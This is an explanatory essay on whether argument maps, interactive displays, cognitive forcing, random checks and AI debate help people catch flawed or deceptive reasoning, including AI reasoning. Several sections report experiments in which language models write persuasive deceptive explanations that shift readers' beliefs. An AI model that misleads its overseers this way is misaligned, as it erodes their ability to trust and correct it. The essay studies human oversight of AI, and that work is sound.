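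If this carries over to argument maps, impressive jargon in a box is more likely to mislead the councillor than the boxes and arrows themselves. But an argument map is very different from a two-bar chart. A map seems to show the reasoning itself, so it could give a false impression of rigour that a bar chart doesn't, a possibility these experiments did not test.

### The Nimrod safety case

Engineers have long worked with safety cases, which are structured arguments that one organisation writes and another has to accept. A safety case uses evidence to argue that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Like an argument map, it starts with a main claim and works down through supporting claims to the evidence. Engineers often draw safety cases as diagrams, most commonly in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has separate symbols for claims, evidence, assumptions and context.

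In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently written a safety case for the Nimrod with the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft, and QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review*, the report of the official inquiry, Haddon-Cave (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

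In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to engineers in the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled how the ministry came to accept the Nimrod safety case. It took four years and several hundred thousand pounds to produce, and the ministry's team signed it off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. At that point, 40% of the risks had not been properly resolved, including the one that later destroyed the aircraft. The safety case did not address the lack of fire suppression in the part of the aircraft where fuel lines ran close to very hot pipes.

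The ministry's team could have noticed many of these gaps. According to the inquiry's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and did not tell its customer how many there were. But the team also failed to read BAE's reports carefully and never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case, and QinetiQ's involvement did not make up for this.

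Nobody involved seems to have had much reason to look for problems. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's finding that people assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Trouche and colleagues describe a similar leniency in people who already agree with an argument's conclusion. The ministry's team had not written most of the argument, but they wanted and expected the same answer as the people who had.

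The aircrew and engineers at the Nimrod's home base were best placed to challenge the case because they had the outside knowledge, but none of them had helped to write it and very few knew that it existed. An engineer who had dealt with fuel leaks might have asked what would happen if leaking fuel reached a hot pipe, just as a depot manager could tell the councillor at once what is wrong with the bus map.

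The inquiry concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. It recommended that the armed forces write such cases themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. It also recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", because the people who write them tend to set out to prove that a system is safe instead of asking how it might fail.

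Haddon-Cave supports having users write the safety case and cites the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a railway inspector testified that safety cases written by outside consultants were "completely ineffective". These experienced people had studied failures closely, but they had no comparison group. Organisations that write their own safety cases can also talk themselves into believing that a system is safe.

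The Nimrod case is weak evidence about diagrams in particular. Haddon-Cave does not say in his speech whether it included one, and much of what went wrong would have gone wrong in any format, because people cannot find faults in a document they haven't read carefully.

Separately, he worried that because a GSN diagram starts with the claim that the system is safe, the people who draw it can end up collecting whatever supports that claim. The diagrams can also become far too complicated. He had seen some that were yards long, and he warned of "a false comfort in complexity".

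Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, similarly warned of what he called the illusion of pictures. He thought that complex, colourful diagrams could make authors and readers overconfident, and pointed out that nobody can judge an argument by counting its boxes. His example of another common fault is a box that claims all identified hazards have an acceptable solution and refers to a separate hazard log. The log's contents may be much messier than the claim suggests. The bus map has the same fault where it reduces a report on two buses in summer to "cut fuel costs by 70%".

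### Do reviewers find more flaws in a diagram?

Supporters of GSN say that it makes safety arguments easier to understand than ordinary prose. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) describes better comprehension as the main benefit for organisations that adopt GSN. The paper's writers were among the principal contributors to the GSN standard, so they know the notation well but are not neutral about it.

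Even if they are right, understanding an argument is only the first step in finding out what is wrong with it. The ministry's team might have understood that the Nimrod case was an argument for the aircraft's safety and still have missed the hot pipe.

The claims for and against GSN described here rest on professional experience, not on counts of the flaws reviewers found in diagrams and in prose. Both sides could be right, since Kelly's warning could apply to careless reviewers and the supporters' claim to careful ones.

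More recently, researchers have tried having language models review safety arguments. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) takes its criteria from the GSN standard. One is that no claim should depend on a conclusion it is supposed to support. A reviewer can check for this circularity by following the arrows. Another criterion requires the reviewer to look for "defeaters", considerations that would make part of the argument fail. To find those, a reviewer often has to know something that isn't in the diagram, as with the depot.

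The researchers converted the diagrams into structured prose before giving them to the models, because the models could process that format more effectively. Any benefit the models got from the explicit structure came without a picture, so we can't infer from their performance whether the picture helps a person.

Language models are also starting to write safety arguments. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) notes that little research on automated review addresses how to detect bias or explain the reviewer's verdicts. If one model wrote the argument and another approved it without a clear explanation, the human overseer would be in much the same position as the ministry's team, relying on the assurances of two technical authorities.

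### When a language model argues for something false

Safety engineers usually worry about authors who are careless or biased. An overseer may also face an AI system whose argument is misleading throughout, either because someone asked it to mislead or because it made a mistake and then justified it. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested how such arguments affect people's beliefs about the news.

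The researchers recruited 589 people in the United States. Each person saw 20 news headlines, some true and some false, and rated each from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then gave its verdict, and the person could change the rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 289 people to see only the verdict, such as "This is TRUE", while the other 300 also saw an explanation. People learned only at the end that some of the feedback was deceptive.

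GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the explanations by completing sentences that began "This is true because" or "This is false because". The researchers selected the better ones, leaving one honest and one deceptive explanation for each of 28 headlines. One false headline claimed that the organisation Planned Parenthood had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation supported this with details of a nationwide bus tour, including a city on the route.

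These are the researchers' estimates of how the wrong verdicts and the explanations changed belief, in points on the five-point scale:

| | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further change with a deceptive explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The verdict caused most of the damage, but the explanations made it worse. So if an AI system's reasons are false, an overseer who sees them along with the answer may be worse off than one who sees only the answer.

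Danry and colleagues also found that people changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This comparison was not part of their registered plan, and it may exaggerate how persuasive the deceptive explanations were. Someone who rated a true headline 4 can go up only one point when an honest explanation confirms the headline, but can go down three when a deceptive one contradicts it. The figures in the table don't have this problem, because they compare people who received the same wrong verdicts with and without explanations.

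Ease of reading probably does not explain the difference between honest and deceptive explanations, because the two sets did not differ significantly in length or reading level. But the experiment did not vary the format, so it did not test whether the same false claim would seem truer in a format that was easier to read. A well-designed map might have that effect.

Danry and colleagues also mention the illusory truth effect, in which people become more likely to believe a false claim after seeing it repeatedly. If the effect applies within a single map, drawing the trial twice could make the savings seem more certain, even to a councillor who never counts the reasons.

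In the experiment, people who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures how well people resist the first answer that comes to mind, were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. People who said they knew more about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. They had rated their own knowledge, so this result could reflect overconfidence and is weak evidence of how real experts would do.

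### Bad logic and false premises

Bad logic in the explanation protected people to some extent. The researchers called an explanation logically invalid if it could be true even if the verdict was wrong. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower with invalid deceptive explanations than with valid ones, a difference about as large as the whole extra effect of deceptive explanations in the table. For true headlines that the AI system had called false, invalid logic made no significant difference.

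The researchers decided which explanations were valid by breaking each one into premises, conclusions and inferences, much as someone building an argument map would. The participants saw only short prose passages, but as a group they seem to have noticed some of the bad inferences. A map might help more people notice them, since an invalid explanation has the same kind of fault as the arrow from quiet buses to low costs.

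But a valid explanation can rest on a false premise, such as a bus tour that nobody announced. A map would put that premise in its own neat box, where it would look like the false 70%. Readers would know which claim to check, which helps if they can check it. Danry and colleagues suggest presenting explanations step by step so people can challenge each premise, but they did not test this.

Even careful researchers can misjudge what is true. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report that also covered trivia questions, includes an example about whether an aircraft's black box is black. It labels "true" as the honest answer and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so the labels are the wrong way round. The researchers had followed fact-checking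 procedures and judged each item independently, but they still missed this plausible false claim. The mistake concerns a trivia question and doesn't directly affect the results for headlines.

Current language models can also write longer and more carefully reasoned arguments than GPT-3. The explanations in this experiment were only a sentence or two long, and the participants had little at stake. An overseer with more time and access to the sources might do better, but might also face a much more skilful author.

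None of the experiments described here compared readers of a deliberately misleading map with readers of the same argument in prose. Researchers could run such a test with the campaigner's argument by planting the six faults in both versions, letting some readers consult the trial report and the letter, and recording which faults each group found. The map would probably help readers most in spotting the faulty arrow from quietness to cost. Without the documents, readers in either group couldn't tell that 70% should be 40%, however well they followed the argument.

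## Do people catch more AI errors when the reasoning is shown as a map?

Whether a map helps depends on the task. In an experiment with 204 people, those who saw an AI system's reasoning as a map caught more of its errors on hard verbal puzzles than those who read the same reasoning as text. On visual puzzles, the map readers did worse. In a study of school mathematics, people also located more errors with an interactive diagram than with plain text, though the diagram came with other aids.

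### The same reasoning as a map and as text

Wang and colleagues ran the puzzle experiment with Graphionale, their system for turning a language model's reasoning into a map. To get a map and a text with the same content, they had GPT-5.4 first map the reasoning for a given answer and then rewrite the map as prose. The prose used headings for the main conclusions, bullet points for the premises, and words such as "because" and "however" in place of the arrows. The model also shortened the claim in each box of the map to a few words, and readers could hover over the box to see the full sentence.

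The text was therefore well organised, which made it harder for the map to outperform it. Neither format recorded how the model had solved the puzzle. To get reasoning for a wrong answer, the researchers picked one at random and had the model argue for it.

A small made-up puzzle shows what this involves:

> Four buses stand in a row. The yellow bus is first from the left and the green bus is second. The red bus is somewhere to the left of the blue bus. Which bus is third?

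The answer is the red bus. If the model had to argue for the blue one, it might produce this map:

```
CONCLUSION
The blue bus is third.

  SUB-CONCLUSION
  The red and blue buses are in third and fourth place.
      PREMISE: The yellow bus is first.
      PREMISE: The green bus is second.

  PREMISE
  The red bus is to the left of the blue bus.
```

Everything below the conclusion is true, but it puts the red bus third. This is a wrong inference, one of three kinds of fault that two coders found when they examined 60 maps arguing for wrong answers:

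| Fault | Share of the 60 maps | How it might look in the bus puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | 17% | No box mentions that red is to the left of blue |
| False evidence | 43% | A box puts blue to the left of red |
| Wrong inference | 50% | The boxes are true but the conclusion doesn't follow |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some maps had more than one fault. Wrong inferences were most common in the verbal puzzles, and false evidence was most common in the visual ones. The faults hardly ever appeared in maps supporting correct answers, so a reader who found a fault had good reason to reject the answer.

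All three faults in the bus puzzle are easy to check because the puzzle contains everything a reader needs. The campaigner's map was harder for the councillor to check because she could find the problem with the depot only by looking elsewhere.

### How the experiment measured trust

Wang and colleagues recruited adults in the United States online and randomly assigned them to verbal or visual puzzles, and to see the reasoning as a map or as text. In the hard verbal puzzles, people worked out the order of seven objects or followed seven objects through a series of swaps. In the easy ones, they worked out when someone had been free to go somewhere. The visual puzzles were grids of shapes with one piece missing, like those in many intelligence tests.

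Participants each did 15 puzzles, five of which came with reasoning for a wrong answer. They answered each puzzle themselves, then saw the reasoning, then gave a final answer. Answering first may keep people from trusting the reasoning too much, but both groups did it, so it can't explain a difference between them. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, which gave them some incentive to check the reasoning.

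The two main measures were over-trust, the share of the AI system's wrong answers that a person accepted, and error correction, the share they replaced with the right answer. Suppose someone sees reasoning for five wrong answers. She accepts two, replaces two with the right answer, and replaces the last with a different wrong answer. Her over-trust and error correction are both 2/5, or 0.4. The last answer counts towards neither measure.

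Error correction seems to include cases where a person solved the puzzle before seeing the reasoning and kept that answer. It therefore measures both resistance to bad reasoning and the ability to learn from finding a fault in it.

Over-trust can be misleading on its own, because someone who rejected every answer would score zero, the best possible score. So the researchers also measured under-trust, the share of the AI system's right answers that a person rejects.

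### Better on hard verbal puzzles, worse on visual ones

These are the differences between map readers and text readers:

| Puzzles | Over-trust with a map | Error correction with a map |
|---|---|---|
| All verbal | 0.144 lower | 0.127 higher |
| Hard verbal | 0.199 lower | 0.182 higher |
| Easy verbal | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| All visual | No significant difference | 0.233 lower |

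On hard verbal puzzles, map readers accepted about two fewer of every ten wrong AI answers and corrected about two more. Each person saw only four wrong answers, so the map prevented less than one mistake per person.

The map may also have made people slightly more suspicious of right answers. Four of the ten hard puzzles came with reasoning for a wrong answer. If map readers had treated right answers just as text readers did, the fall in over-trust would have raised the share of answers that people rightly accepted or rejected by about 0.08 (0.199 × 4/10). The actual rise was 0.057, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference implies that map readers rejected about four more of every hundred right answers than text readers did. That increase is small, but an overseer whose AI system is nearly always right would make these extra rejections much more often than she caught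 an error.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a map helps only when the reasoning is demanding enough. Their conclusion fits the cognitive load account, but the estimate for easy puzzles is imprecise because each person saw only one easy puzzle with reasoning for a wrong answer. The easy and hard verbal puzzles also involved different kinds of questions, and maps may just suit questions about order and swaps better than questions about free time.

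On visual puzzles, map readers corrected fewer wrong answers and rejected about 19 more of every hundred right ones. Some of the drop in error correction seems to come from people who rejected the AI system's answer but then picked another wrong one. The harm appeared on both easy and hard puzzles, unlike the benefit on verbal puzzles.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the map and the task. In a verbal puzzle, each arrow corresponds to a step the reader can check. In a visual puzzle, the boxes describe shapes in words, and the reader has to keep translating those words back into a picture. Participants asked for highlighting on the picture itself.

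The type of fault may also have mattered. As with the campaigner's map, readers can spot a wrong inference from the map alone, but not a false premise. Wrong inferences were most common in verbal puzzles and false evidence in visual ones, so the verbal maps had more of the faults that readers can spot from a map. The experiment can't separate this explanation from the mismatch, because the type of fault varied with the type of puzzle.

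### Preferring the less useful format

People tended to give higher ratings to the format they did worse with. On verbal puzzles, map readers were 0.76 points less satisfied than text readers on a seven-point scale. They also found the maps less usable, felt they had learned less, and reported more mental effort. On visual puzzles, map readers were 0.74 points more satisfied than text readers and found the reasoning more helpful and engaging, though they again reported more effort.

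Each person saw only one format, so these differences are between groups and don't show which format people would choose after seeing both. Even so, a company that chose its display by user satisfaction would have picked text for the verbal puzzles and maps for the visual ones, the worse format in each case.

On visual puzzles, map readers spent an average of 28.2 seconds per puzzle, compared with 36.7 seconds for text readers. Wang and colleagues suggest that map readers felt they understood the reasoning and that this feeling took the place of checking it, much like the illusion of explanatory depth. On verbal puzzles, the two groups took about the same time, so extra reading time does not explain why map readers caught more errors.

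Some of the dissatisfaction with verbal maps may have arisen because the maps helped people catch the AI system's errors. Nearly a quarter of the people who read verbal maps linked their confidence in the design to whether the system had reasoned correctly, compared with 6% of those who read visual maps. One person stopped trusting the system after catching a mistake. That is a sensible reaction to a system that is wrong a third of the time, but it could also lower the person's rating of the map that exposed the mistake.

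The benefit of verbal maps varied with need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the researchers divided people at the middle score, maps lowered over-trust by 0.195 among those above it, while those below it did about equally well with either format.

But people with a higher need for cognition also became more likely to reject right answers when they had a map. The map may have made them more suspicious in general, as well as more careful in their checking. Need for cognition didn't significantly change the map's effect on error correction or on how often people made the right decision overall. An organisation can't safely assume that giving maps to its most thoughtful staff will help them both reject wrong answers and accept right ones.

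### Finding the wrong step in a calculation

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) analysed results from 125 undergraduates who each checked ten worked solutions to school maths problems. Nine of the ten contained an error, such as a wrong calculation or a missing step. The students said whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

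The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four formats. The first was plain text. The second added colour highlighting for important quantities and let students move through the steps one at a time. The third looked like computer code. The fourth was a graph with quantities in boxes and arrows showing the operations that connected them.

| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Found the wrong step | Average seconds per solution |
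|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text with colours and controls | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Students were significantly better at judging solutions and finding wrong steps with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text. They scored highest with the graph, but the interactive formats did not differ significantly from one another in judging solutions. No two formats differed significantly in time taken. Zhou and colleagues report an identical overall test statistic for all three measures, so at least some of those overall results are probably misprints.

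The first column needs careful interpretation because nine of every ten solutions were wrong. A student who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, higher than any group. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the study also provides little evidence about false alarms. The second column is more convincing because a student couldn't find the wrong step just by being suspicious. On that measure, graph readers scored 19 percentage points higher than plain-text readers.

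The graph also came with a summary of the problem, matching colours for each quantity, and buttons for moving through the steps, none of which the plain text had. The text with colours and controls shared most of these features and scored only about six points lower than the graph at finding wrong steps. Much of the graph's gain over plain text may therefore come from features that a designer could add to ordinary text.

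The arrows in Zhou and colleagues' graph show how one number is calculated from others, so the graph isn't quite an argument map either. A student can check an arrow by redoing the calculation, but the councillor has no such procedure for judging how strongly a summer trial of two buses supports a claim about the next ten years.

### More structure without more accuracy

Breaking reasoning into labelled parts does not always help. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six written formats with 50 participants. The researchers planted errors in some of the reasoning and asked people to find them. These are the results for the four most popular formats:

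| Format | Chose it as their favourite | Found the planted error | Saw an error in sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then the solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

The plainest of these formats did best on both accuracy measures. People were much worse at finding errors when the reasoning began with a plan or a template, even though the plan was the most popular format overall.

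Lim and colleagues emphasise the gap between preference and performance, but some of the differences behind it are very small. Thirteen people chose the plan as their favourite and 11 chose the step-by-step format. Each person judged each format only once in the error-finding task, so the difference of 12 or 13 percentage points in false alarms amounts to about three people. Participants also rated the step-by-step format the easiest to understand, so they did recognise some of its strengths. The difference of nearly 40 points in finding errors is harder to dismiss, though the formats also differed in length and wording.

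None of these formats was a diagram, so the result doesn't contradict the benefit that Wang and colleagues found. A plan previews the answer and adds more to read, whereas an argument map lets the reader check one inference at a time. If checking inferences one at a time is what helps, adding sections and headings to an AI system's answer won't have the same effect.

### Why the studies disagree about effort and preference

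In the studies by Wang and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues, people did better with a diagram when they could check each link against a problem in front of them. The studies differ more on whether people like diagrams. The students in Zhou and colleagues' study were most satisfied with the graph, but Wang and colleagues' participants were less satisfied with maps of verbal puzzles.

The text versions used for comparison probably explain some of this. In Zhou's study, students given a colourful graph that they could step through gave higher ratings than those given a plain block of text. Wang's text had headings and bullet points, so it was fairly pleasant to read. The tasks differed too. A school maths problem of four to seven steps makes a small, orderly graph, while a puzzle about seven objects can branch in many directions, and branching was a common complaint about the verbal maps.

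The 18 graduate students in *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) also found a graph easier to use. They saw reasoning that combined several language models' attempts at a question, and the graph marked each step with the number of attempts that included it. Students answered 82% of the comprehension questions correctly with the graph, 82% when they saw the models' votes, and 79% when they saw a debate. These differences were not significant, but the graph took less effort than the votes, by 0.9 points on a five-point scale. The graph saved readers from comparing a dozen separate attempts, which Wang's text readers did not have to do.

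Preference and performance can also agree when there is no diagram. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered LSAT questions with help from an AI system that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw written explanations from a language model got 72.5% of the questions right, while those who saw only the system's answers got 48.5%. The explanations also received the highest ratings for clarity and understanding. Even so, ratings are not a reliable guide to which format works.

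### Is any reasoning better than none?

Everyone in Wang and colleagues' experiment saw reasoning in some format, so it doesn't show whether people with a map did better than they would have with the answer alone. Other studies conflict on whether showing the reasoning helps at all.

On the LSAT questions, people with explanations did best at both accepting the AI system's right answers (89.2%) and recovering from its wrong ones (47.5%). This is encouraging, though they still recovered from fewer than half of the wrong answers.

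*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) is less encouraging. People judged more of an AI system's answers to be correct when they saw its reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. The study had only 25 people in each group, but they had a financial incentive to judge accurately.

Its main measure, false trust, is easy to confuse with over-trust. False trust is the share of the answers a person accepts that are wrong. Suppose an AI system gives six right answers and four wrong ones, and someone accepts all six right answers and two of the wrong ones:

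```
Over-trust  = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers     = 2/4 = 50%
False trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted  = 2/8 = 25%
```

False trust falls when the AI system makes fewer mistakes, even if people are just as bad at noticing them. Over-trust measures only how people respond to the mistakes, so it is better for comparing maps with text. An overseer who wants to know how many of the answers she has approved are wrong would also need false trust.

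### Reasoning trees that people can edit

Other researchers have built displays that let people explore or change an AI system's reasoning, but have mostly measured people's opinions of the displays or how well they follow the reasoning. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Hippo, a system that turns a language model's reasoning into a tree. Users can add, delete or rewrite parts of the tree before the model gives its final answer. Hippo also pauses to prompt users for information, such as a traveller's budget.

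Sixteen people used Hippo and an ordinary text version that they could also edit. They considered personal dilemmas, such as whether to step in when ageing parents struggle with money. These were some of their average ratings on a seven-point scale:

| | Editable text | Hippo |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 |
| Ability to make sense of it | 5.19 | 6.44 |
| Awareness of its assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 |
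| Confidence about their decision | 5.06 | 6.06 |
| Caution when reading the answer | 3.56 | 4.31 |

All the differences except the one in caution were statistically significant. Greater awareness of assumptions could help people find errors, but the dilemmas had no right answers, so Pang and colleagues couldn't test whether it did. Greater confidence is an improvement only if the decisions were also better. Seven people said they became more cautious with Hippo, and seven said they became less cautious. One of those who became less cautious trusted the final answer more because it reflected their own feedback.

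Hippo's users did some building, but usually only when the system asked them to. One said the reasoning made so much sense that there was nothing to change. The branches of Hippo's tree also only divide a topic into smaller topics, so it isn't an argument map. *GroundWork* comes closer, since its users can revise a graph of an argument by narrowing a claim that is too broad or temporarily setting an objection aside.

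In *ReTrace* (2025), people summarised a model's strategy better when they saw its reasoning as an interactive visualisation. They were often surprised by how long the model had spent rechecking a problem it had already solved. The visualisation is useful for understanding what a model did, but people can summarise a strategy accurately without noticing that one of its steps is wrong.

*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a system that helps with errors more directly, by diagramming a model's reasoning and using software to look for faulty steps. An overseer using this kind of display also has to judge when to trust the software. If it misses a false premise, seeing that premise in an unmarked box might reassure her more than reading it in plain text would.

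### From puzzles to real oversight

Wang and colleagues' verbal result is the best evidence here that a map can help someone judge an AI system's argument. But the model defended answers that the researchers had picked at random, many of which must have been hard to defend. An author who wanted to mislead people, like the one in Danry and colleagues' experiment on deceptive explanations, could choose the most plausible wrong answer.

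That author could also replace wrong inferences with false premises that make the conclusions follow, and the map would then lose much of its advantage over text. Half of the maps for wrong answers contained wrong inferences.

The puzzles also had definite right answers and complete evidence. Wang and colleagues point out that real decisions often involve ambiguity and conflicting values. A reader can prove that the blue bus isn't third, but not whether a town should replace its buses this year. Error correction has no clear meaning for such a question, so researchers would need another measure, such as how many planted faults people found.

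Nobody in the puzzle experiment built a map, so it can't compare builders with readers. It also didn't measure lasting skill, because participants never took a later test without the AI system's reasoning. Participants rated how much they had learned, and on verbal puzzles the map readers gave lower ratings than the text readers. But people's ratings of their own puzzle performance were a poor guide to how well they had done, and their ratings of learning may be just as unreliable.

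## What can an overseer do short of building the whole map?

An overseer who has no time to map an argument herself can still do part of a builder's work. She can first write down her own answer or objections, which takes a few minutes. Checking sources or rebuilding one branch takes longer. Each of these steps exposes different faults. Researchers have also tested having a second author argue the other side, which seems to help people most when the first author is often wrong.

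### Answering before looking

The councillor could write down what she thinks about the buses before she opens the campaigner's map. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means making people stop and think at the moment of decision. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and requiring doctors to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

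Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing with 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI system offered suggestions with explanations, but it identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. These are the results for the meals the AI system got wrong:

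| | Picked the right ingredient | Accepted the AI system's wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-trust, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI system to mislead them. Forcing also didn't significantly change accuracy across all the meals. The three forcing methods did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that answering first works better than a 30-second delay.

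On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, cognitive forcing significantly helped only people with a high need for cognition. When the system was wrong, people who liked and trusted it more tended to do worse.

Answering first is clearly not enough by itself. Wang and colleagues' participants all answered first and still accepted some wrong answers. The same happened in the first experiment in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), where 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They then questioned a chatbot that was right on three out of four questions, and were allowed to change their own answers. They finished with 71% correct, slightly less than the 75% they would have got by accepting all the chatbot's original answers.

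An early answer is useful to the councillor mainly because she can compare it with the map. If she wrote "yes, but not this year", she has a reason to look for the map's claims about timing. She can't tell from her answer which box is false.

### Listing objections first

With a few more minutes, she could list the objections she expects and then look for each one on the map, which would make omissions easier to notice. Her list might include the price of the buses, their range and where they would charge. When she found nothing about charging, she would know to ask about the depot.

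She should make the list before reading the map, since the map could steer her towards the issues its author chose to include. This step has some indirect support. Recchia and colleagues cite research from 1984 in which explicitly considering alternatives reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

However, the councillor can list only the objections she can think of. If she doesn't know that batteries wear out, their replacement cost won't be on her list. A councillor who already wants electric buses may also list only a few weak objections.

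### Asking the reader questions

An AI system could also ask the overseer questions instead of telling her what to think. It might ask, "If electric buses use less fuel, does it follow that they cost less over ten years?" She would then have to work out for herself that lower fuel costs don't guarantee lower total costs.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* by having about 200 people judge whether statements were logically sound. People were better at recognising flawed statements when the AI system asked questions than when it gave ordinary explanations or no feedback. Microsoft's guide for designers, *AI-framed questioning*, recommends the technique based on this result. It also warns that attempts to reduce over-reliance can backfire, and advises designers to test them with the system's intended users.

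An AI-written list of things to look up did not help people judge AI answers in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half also received the list, which GPT-4 wrote. Those with the list got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for those without it. Ten other people who did the research without AI help also averaged 73%.

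The quality of the questions may explain this result, since experts thought only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. The tasks also differed, because people in the earlier experiment judged the logic of a statement in front of them, while the freelancers had to research unfamiliar subjects. Questions may therefore be better for helping people spot bad inferences than false premises.

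Whoever writes the questions also decides where the overseer looks. A campaigner could ask several searching questions about fuel and none about the depot.

### Checking a sample of boxes

None of these steps would show the councillor that the fuel saving was 40% instead of 70%. She has to consult the trial report for that. On a large map she may not have time to check every box, so she might check some at random.

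Suppose a map has 40 boxes and she checks 10. If one box is false, she has a 25% chance of finding it. If three are false, the easiest way to work out her chance of finding at least one is to start with the chance of missing all three:

```
One false box
  Chance of finding it:            10/40                   = 25%

Three false boxes
  Chance of missing all three:     30/40 x 29/39 x 28/38   = 41%
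  Chance of finding at least one:  100% - 41%              = 59%

An omitted objection
  Chance of finding it:                                      0%
```

The first false box has a 30 in 40 chance of being one she doesn't check. If she misses it, the second has a 29 in 39 chance of being missed too, and if she misses both, the third has a 28 in 38 chance. To have at least a 90% chance of finding a false box, she would have to check 21 boxes if three were false and 36 if only one was.

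The sample can't include an omitted objection, however many boxes she checks, because the objection has no box. She might still find it by luck, for example if one of the sources is the resident's letter.

A sample with no errors should reassure her only slightly. Suppose she first thinks the map is equally likely to have no false boxes or exactly one. If she checks ten boxes and finds them all true, the probability that the map has a false box falls only from 50% to 43%.

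A partial check may reassure people much more than it should. Freelancers in a study by Recchia and colleagues became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing online research, even when those answers were wrong. The researchers suspect that finding support for any one claim made people more confident in the final answer.

Checks can also fail. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes a check that lets a false claim through from one that a person carries out incorrectly. If the councillor recognised only four in five of the false boxes she checked, her chances in the example would fall from 25% to 20% and from 59% to about 50%.

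She can improve on a random sample by starting with the boxes that matter most, such as the fuel saving. But an author who could predict her choices could put the false claim somewhere else, so she should also check a few boxes at random. She should also read the text around each figure in its source, because she would learn from the trial report and the consultant's report how small the trial was and that the campaigner had counted it twice.

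Software might do some of this checking. Recchia and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to break GPT-4's answers into individual factual claims, checked the claims with web searches, and had the model reach a verdict from the results. This was no more accurate than asking a model the original question, though more recent models may do better.

### Asking a second author for the opposite case

An overseer could instead ask a second author, perhaps another AI system, to map the case against the first author's conclusion. Someone arguing against buying the buses would have a strong reason to mention the depot. The councillor would then have to judge an objection, which is easier than noticing that one is missing.

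Researchers have tested a similar arrangement, called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. They usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer the researchers assign. That answer is typically wrong half the time, and the judge doesn't know when.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. The AI systems could read and quote the stories. Human judges got 88% of the questions right with debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help.

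Later experiments with human judges have also tended to favour hearing both sides, but the benefit has varied:

| | How often the single adviser was right | Judges' accuracy with a single adviser | Judges' accuracy after hearing both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | 50% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 49% | 60% | 70% |
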